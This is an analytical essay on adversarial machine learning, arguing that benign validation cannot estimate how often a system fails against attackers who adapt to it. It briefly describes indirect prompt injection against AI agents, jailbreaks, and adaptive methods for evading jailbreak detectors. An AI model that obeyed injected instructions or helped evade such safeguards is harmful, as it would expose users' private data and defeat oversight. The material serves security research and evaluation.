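# Adversarial adaptation against deployed AI systems, and why ordinary validation does not reveal it

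## Testing before release, and what an attacker changes

Developers usually test an AI system before release on data that resemble the inputs they expect in use. After release, some systems also receive inputs from people who want them to fail, such as spammers, fraudsters, video pirates and anyone trying to get past a camera. These people look for inputs that the system gets wrong, rather than sending a random sample, and when its owners fix it they look for others. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. One of its standing problems is how well a test score from before release predicts performance under attack.

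Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a small-scale example of the problem in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. It was part of Squad X, a programme that aimed to increase squads' situational awareness and lethality (DARPA, 2018). Phil Root, the programme's manager, told Scharre that Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to supply it with training data. On the seventh day they played a game in which any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win. Eight tried, and the detector missed all eight. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two more approached under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

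This anecdote comes from a book and is thinly documented. The date of the trial is unclear. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) reports a DARPA spokesperson's statement that the trial was an early prototype test and that detection exceeded expectations in the next experiment, in a far more challenging environment. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. Neither outlet explains how the other three Marines got through or reports how often the detector caught people who walked up to it normally, so there is no baseline. Still, the mechanism is clear enough. The detector had learned to pick out people walking, and the Marines were well placed to know this because they had done the walking it learned from.

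### Held-out data and the i.i.d. assumption

Developers train a model by running an algorithm that adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A model can do this by nearly memorising the examples, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore hold back part of the data, train on the rest, and score the finished model on the held-out part. The essay *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes this split as perhaps the most important rule in machine learning. If the score is good enough, the developers deploy the model. After that, the parameters usually stay frozen, and the same model handles new inputs indefinitely, as Goodfellow explains in *A Research Agenda* (2019).

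A score on old data predicts performance on new data only if the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). As Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, examples are identically distributed when they all come from the same source, with the same chance of each kind of input turning up, and independent when no example influences which one comes next. Drawing marbles from an urn, and putting each one back before the next draw, meets both conditions. Someone who has drawn a few hundred marbles can estimate the share of red ones and expect it to hold tomorrow, provided nobody changes the urn's contents. Statisticians call data stationary when their distribution stays the same over time.

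Benign validation means testing a system on data that somebody gathered without anyone trying to make it fail: photographs that people took for their own reasons, questions that ordinary customers typed in, Marines walking about. (Some practitioners reserve "validation" for the data they use to tune a model. In the phrase "benign validation" the word covers the final test as well.)

### Drift and adaptation

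The inputs to a deployed system often change for reasons unrelated to its weaknesses, which is called benign distribution shift, or drift. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign blown over by the wind, which a driving system that learned from upright signs will meet sooner or later. The wind blows signs over regardless of whether a car is likely to misread them. Drift can still do a lot of harm, but developers can sample it. They can photograph signs after storms, add the pictures to the test set and get a new estimate of how well the system performs.

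In adversarial adaptation, an attacker changes the inputs in response to what the system gets wrong or how its owners defend it. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match while evading an automatic system that compares streams with the copyrighted original. The pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, which their viewers tolerate as long as they can enjoy the fight. If the platform trains its system to recognise cropped pictures, the pirates have a strong incentive to switch to an alteration it does not yet recognise.

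A single input may not show whether an attacker was involved, since either a vandal or the wind can knock over a stop sign. In a lecture, Goodfellow shows a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". He first uses it to show how much users' photographs differ from tidy datasets. He later counts it as an adversarial example, because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. An adversarial example, by this definition, is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it succeeds and whether or not it is a slightly altered copy of another picture.

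Scharre classifies the Marines' game as distributional shift, which is accurate but incomplete. The training data did not include somersaulting people, but people rarely somersault for 300 metres, and these Marines did so to evade the detector.

Choosing inputs in this way violates both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. The inputs no longer come from the same source, because the attacker prefers unusual ones. They are also no longer independent, because an attacker who finds one input that works can keep sending it.

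Gilmer and colleagues add that whether the defender can catch up depends on how the pirates choose their inputs. If the pirates follow a procedure that doesn't depend on the platform's model, such as always cropping the picture by the same amount, they produce a fixed distribution of inputs. The platform can collect samples of it, test on them, and train its model to resist them (adversarial training). If the procedure does depend on the model, there is no fixed distribution to collect, because each new version of the model changes what the pirates will send.

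### The threat model

Security researchers use a threat model to specify what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources the attacker has. The claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning without a threat model.

Attackers need different kinds of errors. The person pirating the boxing match can use any error that lets the stream through. An intruder at a face-recognition checkpoint needs the system to mistake them for someone who has access, because a match with a random stranger would not let them in.

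Attackers also face different limits on the input. The pirate's video must still show the fight and a piece of malware must still run, but a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can present anything at all. Much of the early research on adversarial examples assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling case.

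An attacker's chances also depend on how many times they can try and what happens when they fail. Goodfellow compares an intruder at a guarded checkpoint with someone trying to get a fake image past a detector. The intruder wears patterned glasses meant to make the face recogniser report someone on the permitted list. Each failure risks arrest, and returning in different glasses raises the risk, so a low error rate on such disguises is a deterrent. The person spreading a fake image has a much easier task, because they can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector flags, and lose nothing when one fails. Almost any image that gets through will do, since many different images could damage a given political cause. A detector that does very well on a random collection of real and fake images could therefore do poorly here, and could even make matters worse by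 lending credibility to the fakes it passes.

The guard's protection is also weaker than it looks if the face recogniser is on sale, because the intruders can buy a copy, test disguises on it in private, and come to the gate only when they have a disguise that works.

The number of attempts affects how to interpret the attack success rate, the field's most common measure. The term can mean the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt does. With many attempts per case, the rate per case can be far higher than the rate per attempt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for the security of AI agents, therefore treats the attacker model and the search budget as part of the measurement.

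### What the attacker can see, and whether the attack responds

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's architecture, its parameters and perhaps its training data, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but researchers study it to test a system against the worst case, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US standards institute NIST. This makes the tests less realistic. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) complains that demonstrations of attacks on AI have mostly taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data completely and have access to the system's inner workings. Many cases lie between the extremes. Goodfellow notes that authors use "black box" inconsistently and asks them to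 specify exactly how much access their attacker has.

A static attack is one that testers fix in advance, without regard to the defence they are testing. A typical example is a list of published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack against the particular defence. This does not require white-box access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the attacker as querying the defended system and refining the attack. The survey also reports that most security evaluations of agents still use a fixed attack strategy.

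In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model and uses it against another. This can work because inputs that fool one model often fool others. The attacker can train the stand-in model on whatever data are available and hope the attack also works on the target. Alternatively, the attacker can send inputs to the target, record its outputs and train the stand-in to imitate them. The second method makes the attack partly a response to the target, so transfer attacks are not always static.

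Careful authors state which kind of attacker they tested against. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, assumes an attacker who submits published prompts without access to the detector, and it explicitly excludes adaptive evasion. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the defence, and its authors flag the one defence they could not attack adaptively within their budget. Both designs are legitimate. A detector that misses published jailbreaks already has a problem, but catching them does not show how well it would withstand someone trying to evade that particular detector.

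Indirect prompt injection is an attack on language models that read other people's material. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The agent receives its user's instructions and the documents it works on through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email. The agent may follow these instead of the user's and, for example, forward private messages to a stranger.

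Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures. Some owners do it continuously. Because a red team searches where failures seem likely, the number of failures it finds depends on its skill and effort and is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

### The claim

The claim examined here is that benign validation can estimate how often a system fails on the kind of data the validation samples, but cannot by itself estimate how often the system fails on inputs someone chooses in response to it.

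A further assumption can connect the two quantities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point about benchmarks that a test that finds no harm supports no conclusion about deployment unless some assumption links the test data to the deployment data. For drift, such an assumption is often reasonable and fairly easy to check. Next month's customers will probably resemble this month's, and the developer can check in a month. For an attack, the assumption has to cover the attacker too. For example, it might be that finding a failure costs more than exploiting it would bring in, or that nobody gets enough tries. A test set of ordinary photographs contains no information about either. Random testing can show, within mathematical limits, that failures are rare, but whether they are rare enough depends on who is searching and for how long.

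This claim does not imply that a system with a high score is easy to attack, or that the score is useless. A squad also needs a detector that notices people who are walking. Models with fewer ordinary errors may also tend to be harder to attack. If that held reliably, benign scores would be a usable proxy for security, and the claim would be true but of little practical importance. Whether it holds has to be tested, and the answer may well differ between spam filters, cameras and language models.

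Adding attacks to the test set helps, and the test is then no longer benign validation. But people designed those attacks against an earlier system, or against no particular system, so in a new test they are a static attack. They can show whether a repair stops the old inputs, but someone still has to search for the inputs that attackers will choose after the repair.

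## What random testing can prove about a system under attack

Random tests that find no failures prove something about a system, but how much they prove against an attacker depends on how the attacker looks for failures.

### Ordinary risk and adaptive risk

Take a classifier $f$, a program that assigns a label to each input $x$, and write $y$ for the correct label. Suppose that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution $P$. The classifier's ordinary risk is its expected error under $P$, meaning the chance that it mislabels the next input:

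$$R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(x)\neq y]$$

An attacker who has observed the classifier does not draw from $P$. Write $S(f)$ for the set of inputs that this attacker can produce, given what they have seen, what their goal allows and how long they can search. The adaptive risk is the worst error over that set:

$$A(f) = \max_{(x,y)\in S(f)} \mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, its adaptive risk is 1 if the attacker can reach even one mistake and 0 otherwise. Ordinary risk is an average, so it can fall to one in a billion while adaptive risk stays at 1.

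Research papers on attacks often report a quantity between these two. The researchers sample many pictures at random from $P$, let the attacker make the most damaging small change to each, and average the errors. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is still an expectation over the data and not a worst-case guarantee, because the attacker cannot choose the starting picture.

### The bound from N clean tests

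Suppose testers draw $N$ inputs independently from $P$ and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true error rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^N$. This equals 5% when $r = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, which is very close to $3/N$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A system with an error rate above $3/N$ would therefore fail at least once in more than 95% of such $N$-input tests, so $3/N$ is called an upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence. After 3,000 inputs with no errors, for example, the bound is one in 1,000.

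The derivation assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from $P$, that the developers haven't used them to tune the system, and that someone recognises every failure. Applying the result to deployment also requires that the system stay the same and that its later inputs come from $P$.

Even without an attacker, random testing gives only a weak bound on the failure rate at the scale of a popular product. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model for which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make it comply with a request it should refuse. Testers who tried a million prompts would most likely never find one, yet about a hundred would appear among ten billion prompts in deployment. The testers also couldn't rule out a much higher number, because a million tests without a failure only bound the rate at three in a million, which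 allows up to 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

The bound also limits what an attacker can achieve by guessing. An attacker who draws inputs at random from $P$ needs $1/r$ tries on average to find a mistake, which is at least $N/3$ if the true rate is under the bound. With 100 tries against a system that passed a million tests, their chance of success is at most about 0.03%. With a million tries, it could be as high as 95%. To make successful guessing unlikely, testers therefore need to run far more tests than the attacker will make tries.

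### Finding one mistake and repeating it

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues described the guessing attack, named it the test set attack, and proposed it as a sanity check on published defences. The attacker feeds in ordinary, unaltered inputs until the system gets one wrong. Every defence the paper surveyed was vulnerable, since all of them had reported some errors on ordinary test data. Many made more of these errors than an undefended model, which made them easier targets for this attack. The attack requires no expertise, and the paper includes examples from Twitter, where users of Not Hotdog, a phone app for identifying hot dogs in pictures, had posted things that fooled it, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

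Goodfellow worked out what happens when the attacker then sends the same mistake again and again. His example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories with 10,000 test images. A classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after 50 random images on average. If the attacker can send 10,000 images in all, they repeat that mistake for the remaining 9,950, and the classifier's error rate under attack is 99.51%. In general, for an attacker who can send $m$ inputs, he gives the error rate under attack as

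$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If a fixed classifier has an ordinary error rate $r$ above zero, its failure rate under attack approaches 1 as the number of inputs $m$ grows, so it fails almost all the time if it stays in service long enough. To keep failures to 5% of 10,000 inputs, its ordinary error rate would have to be roughly one in 10,000. Goodfellow thinks ambiguous inputs are more common than that in many tasks, in which case even the best possible classifier would err too often.

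His figure is too lenient. The formula assumes that every attacker waits exactly the average time for the first mistake. This makes no real difference at 2%, but it matters a lot when the average wait is about as long as the whole attack, because some attackers find a mistake early and still have thousands of inputs left. Averaged over all attackers, the expected share of failures is closely approximated by $1-(1-e^{-rm})/(rm)$.

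| Ordinary error rate | Average tries to first mistake | Failures in 10,000 inputs, Goodfellow's formula | Failures, averaged over attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3,333 | 67% | 68% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | below zero | 5% |

Meeting the 5% target requires an error rate closer to one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 random tests without an error to establish. For a classifier that got all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set right, the $3/N$ bound is three errors in 10,000. On that evidence alone, an attacker with 10,000 inputs might still make it fail about two thirds of the time.

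Goodfellow considers the obvious remedies. Adversarial training doesn't help here because it doesn't usually lower the ordinary error rate and often raises it. Having the classifier pick its answers partly at random, from fixed probabilities, complicates the attack because a mistake may not repeat. But if a wrong answer is more likely than a right one on even a single input, the attacker can keep submitting that input and cause errors more than half the time. Letting the classifier decline to answer lowers $r$, but not to zero.

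A classifier that stores every input and declines to answer any repeat does work in this toy setting. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, and the error rate falls back to $r$ or below. Goodfellow calls this a "hello world" defence and doesn't recommend it for real use. Attackers can get around it by adding a little noise to each copy, and it also rejects legitimate repeats, which are common, such as one email sent to many people. It also fails against an attacker with white-box access, who can collect thousands of different mistakes in private before sending the first.

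The attack is much weaker when the attacker needs a specific wrong answer. As a rough model, Goodfellow divides the error rate $r$ by the number of categories. At a 2% error rate, the attacker needs about 500 tries on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and about 50,000 on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection with a thousand. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a category, waiting for a chosen mistake is close to hopeless.

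### Mistakes that random tests do not reach

The test set attack relies on mistakes that turn up by chance. Attackers can also search for mistakes, and a search can find ones that would practically never turn up by chance. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly. Their classifier has to decide which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions.

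They trained a neural network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. It made no mistakes, so the $3/N$ bound puts its error rate below about 1.5 in ten million. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and repeatedly nudging it in whichever direction most increased the network's error, while keeping it on its own sphere. The correct answer therefore never changed, and the random test could in principle have drawn any point along the way.

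This search found mistakes close to random points. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest mistake was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The same paper describes a second network, designed so that the researchers could tell whether it made any mistakes by checking that 500 numbers all lay between about 0.59 and 1. When they trained it on unlimited data, all 500 were in range, so the network was provably perfect. With a training set of only a million points, 325 were out of range. This flawed network still made no mistakes on 20 million random points, and the researchers estimated its error rate at about $10^{-20}$, which is too low for any feasible number of random tests to distinguish it from the perfect network.

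Gilmer, Metz and colleagues also proved that on this dataset nearby mistakes are unavoidable for any classifier that makes mistakes at all often. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. The arrangement that keeps mistakes as far as possible from everything else is a compact cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers just 1% of the surface reaches down to within about 0.10 of the equator, where most of the other points are. If $\mu$ is the error rate on the inner sphere and $n$ the number of dimensions, then the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most on the order of

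$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues checked by simulation that this expression closely matches the best achievable distance. For $n=500$ and an error rate of 1% it comes to 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. For an error rate of three in ten million, the most that ten million clean tests on the inner sphere allow, it comes to 0.22. Cutting the error rate by a factor of more than 30,000 only about doubles the distance.

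Much of this may not carry over to photographs, because the proof relies on points being spread evenly over the sphere, and natural images are not spread evenly. The same researchers looked at MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. They constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. On MNIST, then, the error rate alone doesn't force mistakes to be close, and a developer may be able to push them further away without reducing the error rate. Adversarial training had already done this to some extent.

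Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, reached a related result without using the error rate. Their theorem depends on how spread out a category's inputs are. Let $V$ be the category's highest density relative to an even spread over the sphere, and suppose the classifier gives that category's label to at most half the sphere. Then a random member of the category is either misclassified or within distance $\epsilon$ of a point with a different label, with probability at least

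$$1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

In 500 dimensions, for a category spread evenly over half the sphere ($V=2$), this is at least 99.5% when $\epsilon = 0.15$. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. One weakness is that their definition counts any nearby point that the classifier labels differently, even if the correct label has also changed, which never happens in the spheres experiment.

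They also list ways a classifier could escape this guarantee. If a category's inputs are tightly concentrated, $V$ is enormous and the guarantee is empty. Adding dimensions also doesn't by itself make a classifier easier to fool. Enlarging every MNIST digit adds pixels without changing how hard the best possible classifier is to fool, relative to the image's size. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool than classifiers for enlarged MNIST digits, although an image in either set consists of about 3,100 numbers. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

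Neither theorem covers how much work it takes to find the mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues note that finding them could be computationally hard even where they exist. The paper that introduced the test set attack contains a disagreement about this. Its main text argues that a classifier which errs on a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in a signed subsection, arguing that security depends on whether mistakes are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He cites a standard attack that makes a single calculated change to each picture. The altered pictures fill a volume of zero, yet most undefended models get them wrong. The spheres experiment seems to support Goodfellow, since a routine search still found mistakes when the error rate was too small to measure.

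### Who moves first

All of these attacks have one thing in common: the defender has fixed the model before the attacker chooses an input. Gilmer and colleagues treat this as one of the rules of a game between the two sides, and the rule makes a large difference. Write $R_Q(f)$ for the error rate of model $f$ on an attacker's distribution of inputs $Q$. Then

$$\max_Q \min_f R_Q(f) \;\le\; \min_f \max_Q R_Q(f)$$

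The left side is the defender's loss when the attacker commits to a distribution first and the defender picks the best model for it. The right side is the loss when the defender commits first. The left side can never be larger, because a defender who moves second can always use the model they would have picked without knowing the distribution. The difference can be as large as possible, as when a customs officer can watch only one of two roads. If the smuggler commits to a road first and the officer learns which, nothing gets through, but if the officer commits first and the smuggler learns which, everything does.

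An attacker whose procedure ignores the defender's model, such as cropping every pirated video by the same amount, in effect moves first, because the defender can sample the procedure's output and learn it. The $3/N$ bound also applies to such a procedure. If a system blocks all 3,000 independent prompts sampled from a jailbreak generator, testers can conclude at 95% confidence that the generator succeeds less than once in 1,000 prompts. This conclusion holds as long as attackers keep using that generator and nobody changes the system.

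Gilmer and colleagues tried a simple attack on an MNIST classifier. Its developers had trained it to withstand small changes to the pixels, and it had survived many attempts to break it within those limits. The attack drew a line across the digit in a random direction, used no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to succeed. Testing within the original limits had not measured whether the classifier could handle such lines. But since the line-drawing procedure doesn't depend on the model, a defender who saw it could generate any number of digits with lines across them and train on those.

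An attack procedure that depends on the model gives the defender no fixed target. A defender can still measure how often a particular search algorithm beats a particular frozen model, but the result no longer applies once the model is retrained, and it doesn't cover attackers with a better search. According to Gilmer and colleagues, confusion about this point caused a cycle of failed defences. Researchers proposed statistical tests for spotting adversarial examples, which could work if attackers had to choose their inputs before seeing the tests. Other researchers then adapted their attacks to the tests and defeated many of them.

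Goodfellow concludes, more radically, that the defender should stop committing to a model before the attacker acts. He calls any fixed model a "sitting duck" and argues that models should keep changing during deployment, fast enough that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. But he acknowledges that, although developers can check a frozen model thoroughly before release, they have no way to check in advance that a model will keep updating itself safely.

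### Forecasting failures from near misses

The $3/N$ bound uses very little of the information in a test, because it counts an easy pass and a narrow one the same. Newer methods do much better by measuring how close each test came to failure. A language model's answers are partly random, so a prompt it usually refuses may occasionally produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability, $p$. They convert each $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test set. These scores tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They extend the line to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

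Jones and colleagues tested this on automatically generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated, the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. These forecasts provide far more information than a pass-fail test of 900 prompts with no failures, which would only bound the failure rate at one in 300.

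Other methods need fewer samples to measure the individual probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method and shows that checking a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To avoid so much sampling, they altered a copy of the model to misbehave more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

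*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare model behavior without access to the model's internals. The method splits a rare event into stages. For example, it finds the worst tenth of a batch of prompts, generates more prompts like those, and finds the worst tenth again. It then multiplies the fractions, so four such stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. The paper uses this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or endlessly repetitive answers, with as few as 200 queries.

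These methods weaken the objection that small tests can't detect rare failures, but they are of little help against an attacker because each estimates a probability under some fixed distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They describe the adversaries in their misuse experiments as non-adaptive and acknowledge that real ones may adjust their prompts to the model. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they warn against reading them as rates in actual use. They also describe the opposite problem with automated red teaming, which finds severe failures by shifting towards prompts that cause them but no longer measures how probable those failures were.

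Angell and colleagues illustrate how much the distribution matters. They had another language model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to get past safeguards. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, it ranged from about one in 5,000 to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. When they pooled the rewordings and split them at random, estimates from 30% of the pool reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. The method is designed for random splits like this, but a person who tries 25 wordings and keeps the best is not drawing at random from the pool.

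The forecasts can also fail without an attacker. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the straight-line method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, their forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60, even though they had split the prompts at random. Their explanation is that a kind of prompt can be common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. The line then describes only the ordinary kinds, and a forecaster who sees only those cannot do better without some other information about the rare kind.

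Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecaster. They train the model so that its worst failures fall on the forecaster's line. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The idea is promising for ordinary use, but against an attacker the same gap remains and is probably wider, because an attacker has a reason to look for the rare kinds of input that the test set lacks.

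### Attackers who get few tries

Worst-case analysis assumes an attacker with unlimited time and nothing to lose, but many attackers have limited time or something to lose. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $q$ and the attacker gets $t$ independent tries. Their chance of succeeding at least once is $1-(1-q)^t$, which is at most $tq$. If $q$ and $t$ are both small, the system may be secure enough even though it makes mistakes that an attacker with unlimited time would find.

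Goodfellow's guarded gate and his detector of faked images are the two extremes. If patterned glasses get an intruder past the face recogniser 2% of the time, and the guard arrests anyone who fails, the intruder gets only one attempt ($t = 1$) and faces a 98% chance of arrest. An organisation that owns a copy of the recogniser can test disguises in private, but a low success rate means that the glasses work on few faces, so it must still recruit someone who has both a suitable face and the skills for the mission. Goodfellow considers this a mitigating factor, not a complete defence.

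Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes, which looks better than the recogniser's 98%. Someone uploading different fakes from anonymous accounts has an even chance of getting one through within 69 tries and a 95% chance within about 300. Limiting queries per user would help, as Goodfellow suggests, but only if people can't easily open more accounts.

A defence can reduce accuracy in ordinary use, so developers also have to weigh that loss against the threat of attack. Goodfellow recommends estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper on the rules of the game, a defended image classifier was the better choice only if attackers using one specified method accounted for at least 7.1% of use. Below that, the additional mistakes it made in ordinary use outweighed the benefit.

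The argument from few tries is sound, but it requires a value for $q$, and validation on benign inputs measures $r$ instead. The two can differ greatly, as the lines drawn across MNIST digits showed. A developer relying on a limited number of tries therefore has to estimate $q$ by attacking the system, and repeat the estimate when attackers change their method.

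## Ordinary drift and adversarial change compared over time

Old data sorted by date can show how quickly a system's performance declines after release. The decline usually has both ordinary and adversarial causes, and separating their effects is much harder than measuring the total decline.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Suppose a developer's training data come from a distribution $P_0$ over inputs $x$ and correct labels $y$, and the system later receives data from a different distribution $P_1$. Statisticians classify such differences by which parts of the distribution change.

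In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not:

$$P_1(x)\neq P_0(x),\qquad P_1(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x)$$

For a detector of malicious phone apps, this happens when ordinary developers start using the functions of a new Android version. In label shift, the labels' proportions change, but the inputs with each label look the same as before:

$$P_1(y)\neq P_0(y),\qquad P_1(x\mid y)=P_0(x\mid y)$$

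An example would be malware growing from 6% to 18% of new apps without looking any different. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes:

$$P_1(y\mid x)\neq P_0(y\mid x)$$

This happens when a combination of permissions that used to indicate malware becomes normal among harmless apps. Malware researchers often call all three "concept drift", even when attackers made the changes on purpose.

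An attack can cause covariate shift, label shift or concept shift. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats text that an attacker has altered as covariate shift. An attacker who sends more of the same malware causes label shift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes attackers who imitate harmless inputs so exactly that the model's features no longer distinguish the two. The same $x$ is then malicious more often than before, which is concept shift, and retraining on the same features can't fix it.

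### What makes a change adversarial

The three definitions don't mention the model, but a description of an attack has to. Liang (2022), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, studies an attacker who moves each input $x$ to

$$x'=\arg\max_{z}\left[L_f(z)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert z-x\rVert^2\right]$$

where $L_f(z)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ at input $z$, and $\gamma$ sets how cheaply the attacker can move. The new inputs depend on $f$, and they move towards its errors. Two further criteria concern what happens next: the attacker responds to repairs, and can repeat a successful input at will.

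Loan applicants are a borderline case for the first criterion. If they learn what affects their score under a model, they may make changes that raise it, as long as the gain outweighs the effort or expense. Researchers call this strategic classification. Its mathematics closely resembles Liang's, with the applicant's score in place of the model's loss. An applicant who responds to the model by paying off debts may become a better risk, so the higher score can be correct. One who responds by moving a debt to a relative's card for a month pushes the model towards an error, because the score rises without the applicant becoming a better risk.

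Performative prediction is the more general situation in which deploying a model changes the data it meets, whether or not anyone is trying to influence it. If a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet road, it may cause a jam there and make its own forecast wrong, although no driver wanted that. Write $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss. Retraining has reached a stable point $\theta^*$ when

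$$\theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^*)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

so that the model is already the best one for the data it produces. Under suitable conditions on the loss, repeated retraining converges to such a point if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Attackers often respond abruptly, since closing one loophole can send all of them to another.

Inputs can also shift towards a system's errors without anyone reacting to the system. Suppose malware authors know nothing about a detector and release programs more or less at random. The detector stops the programs it recognises, and other criminals copy the ones that get through, so a growing share of malware is the kind the detector misses. This makes an old validation score misleading in much the same way as adversarial adaptation does, although it isn't adversarial adaptation in the strict sense.

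A change in attacks may be a response to one model's repairs but not to another's. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary chatbot queries from February to December 2023, partly by sampling jailbreaks according to their popularity on a website that collected them. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. People were looking for prompts that worked on chatbots, whose makers kept improving their safeguards, but they had never encountered this detector, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to it. The change was therefore adversarial for the chatbots but closer to ordinary drift for the detector, so the 5.5% miss rate is weak evidence of how often it would miss someone trying to evade it.

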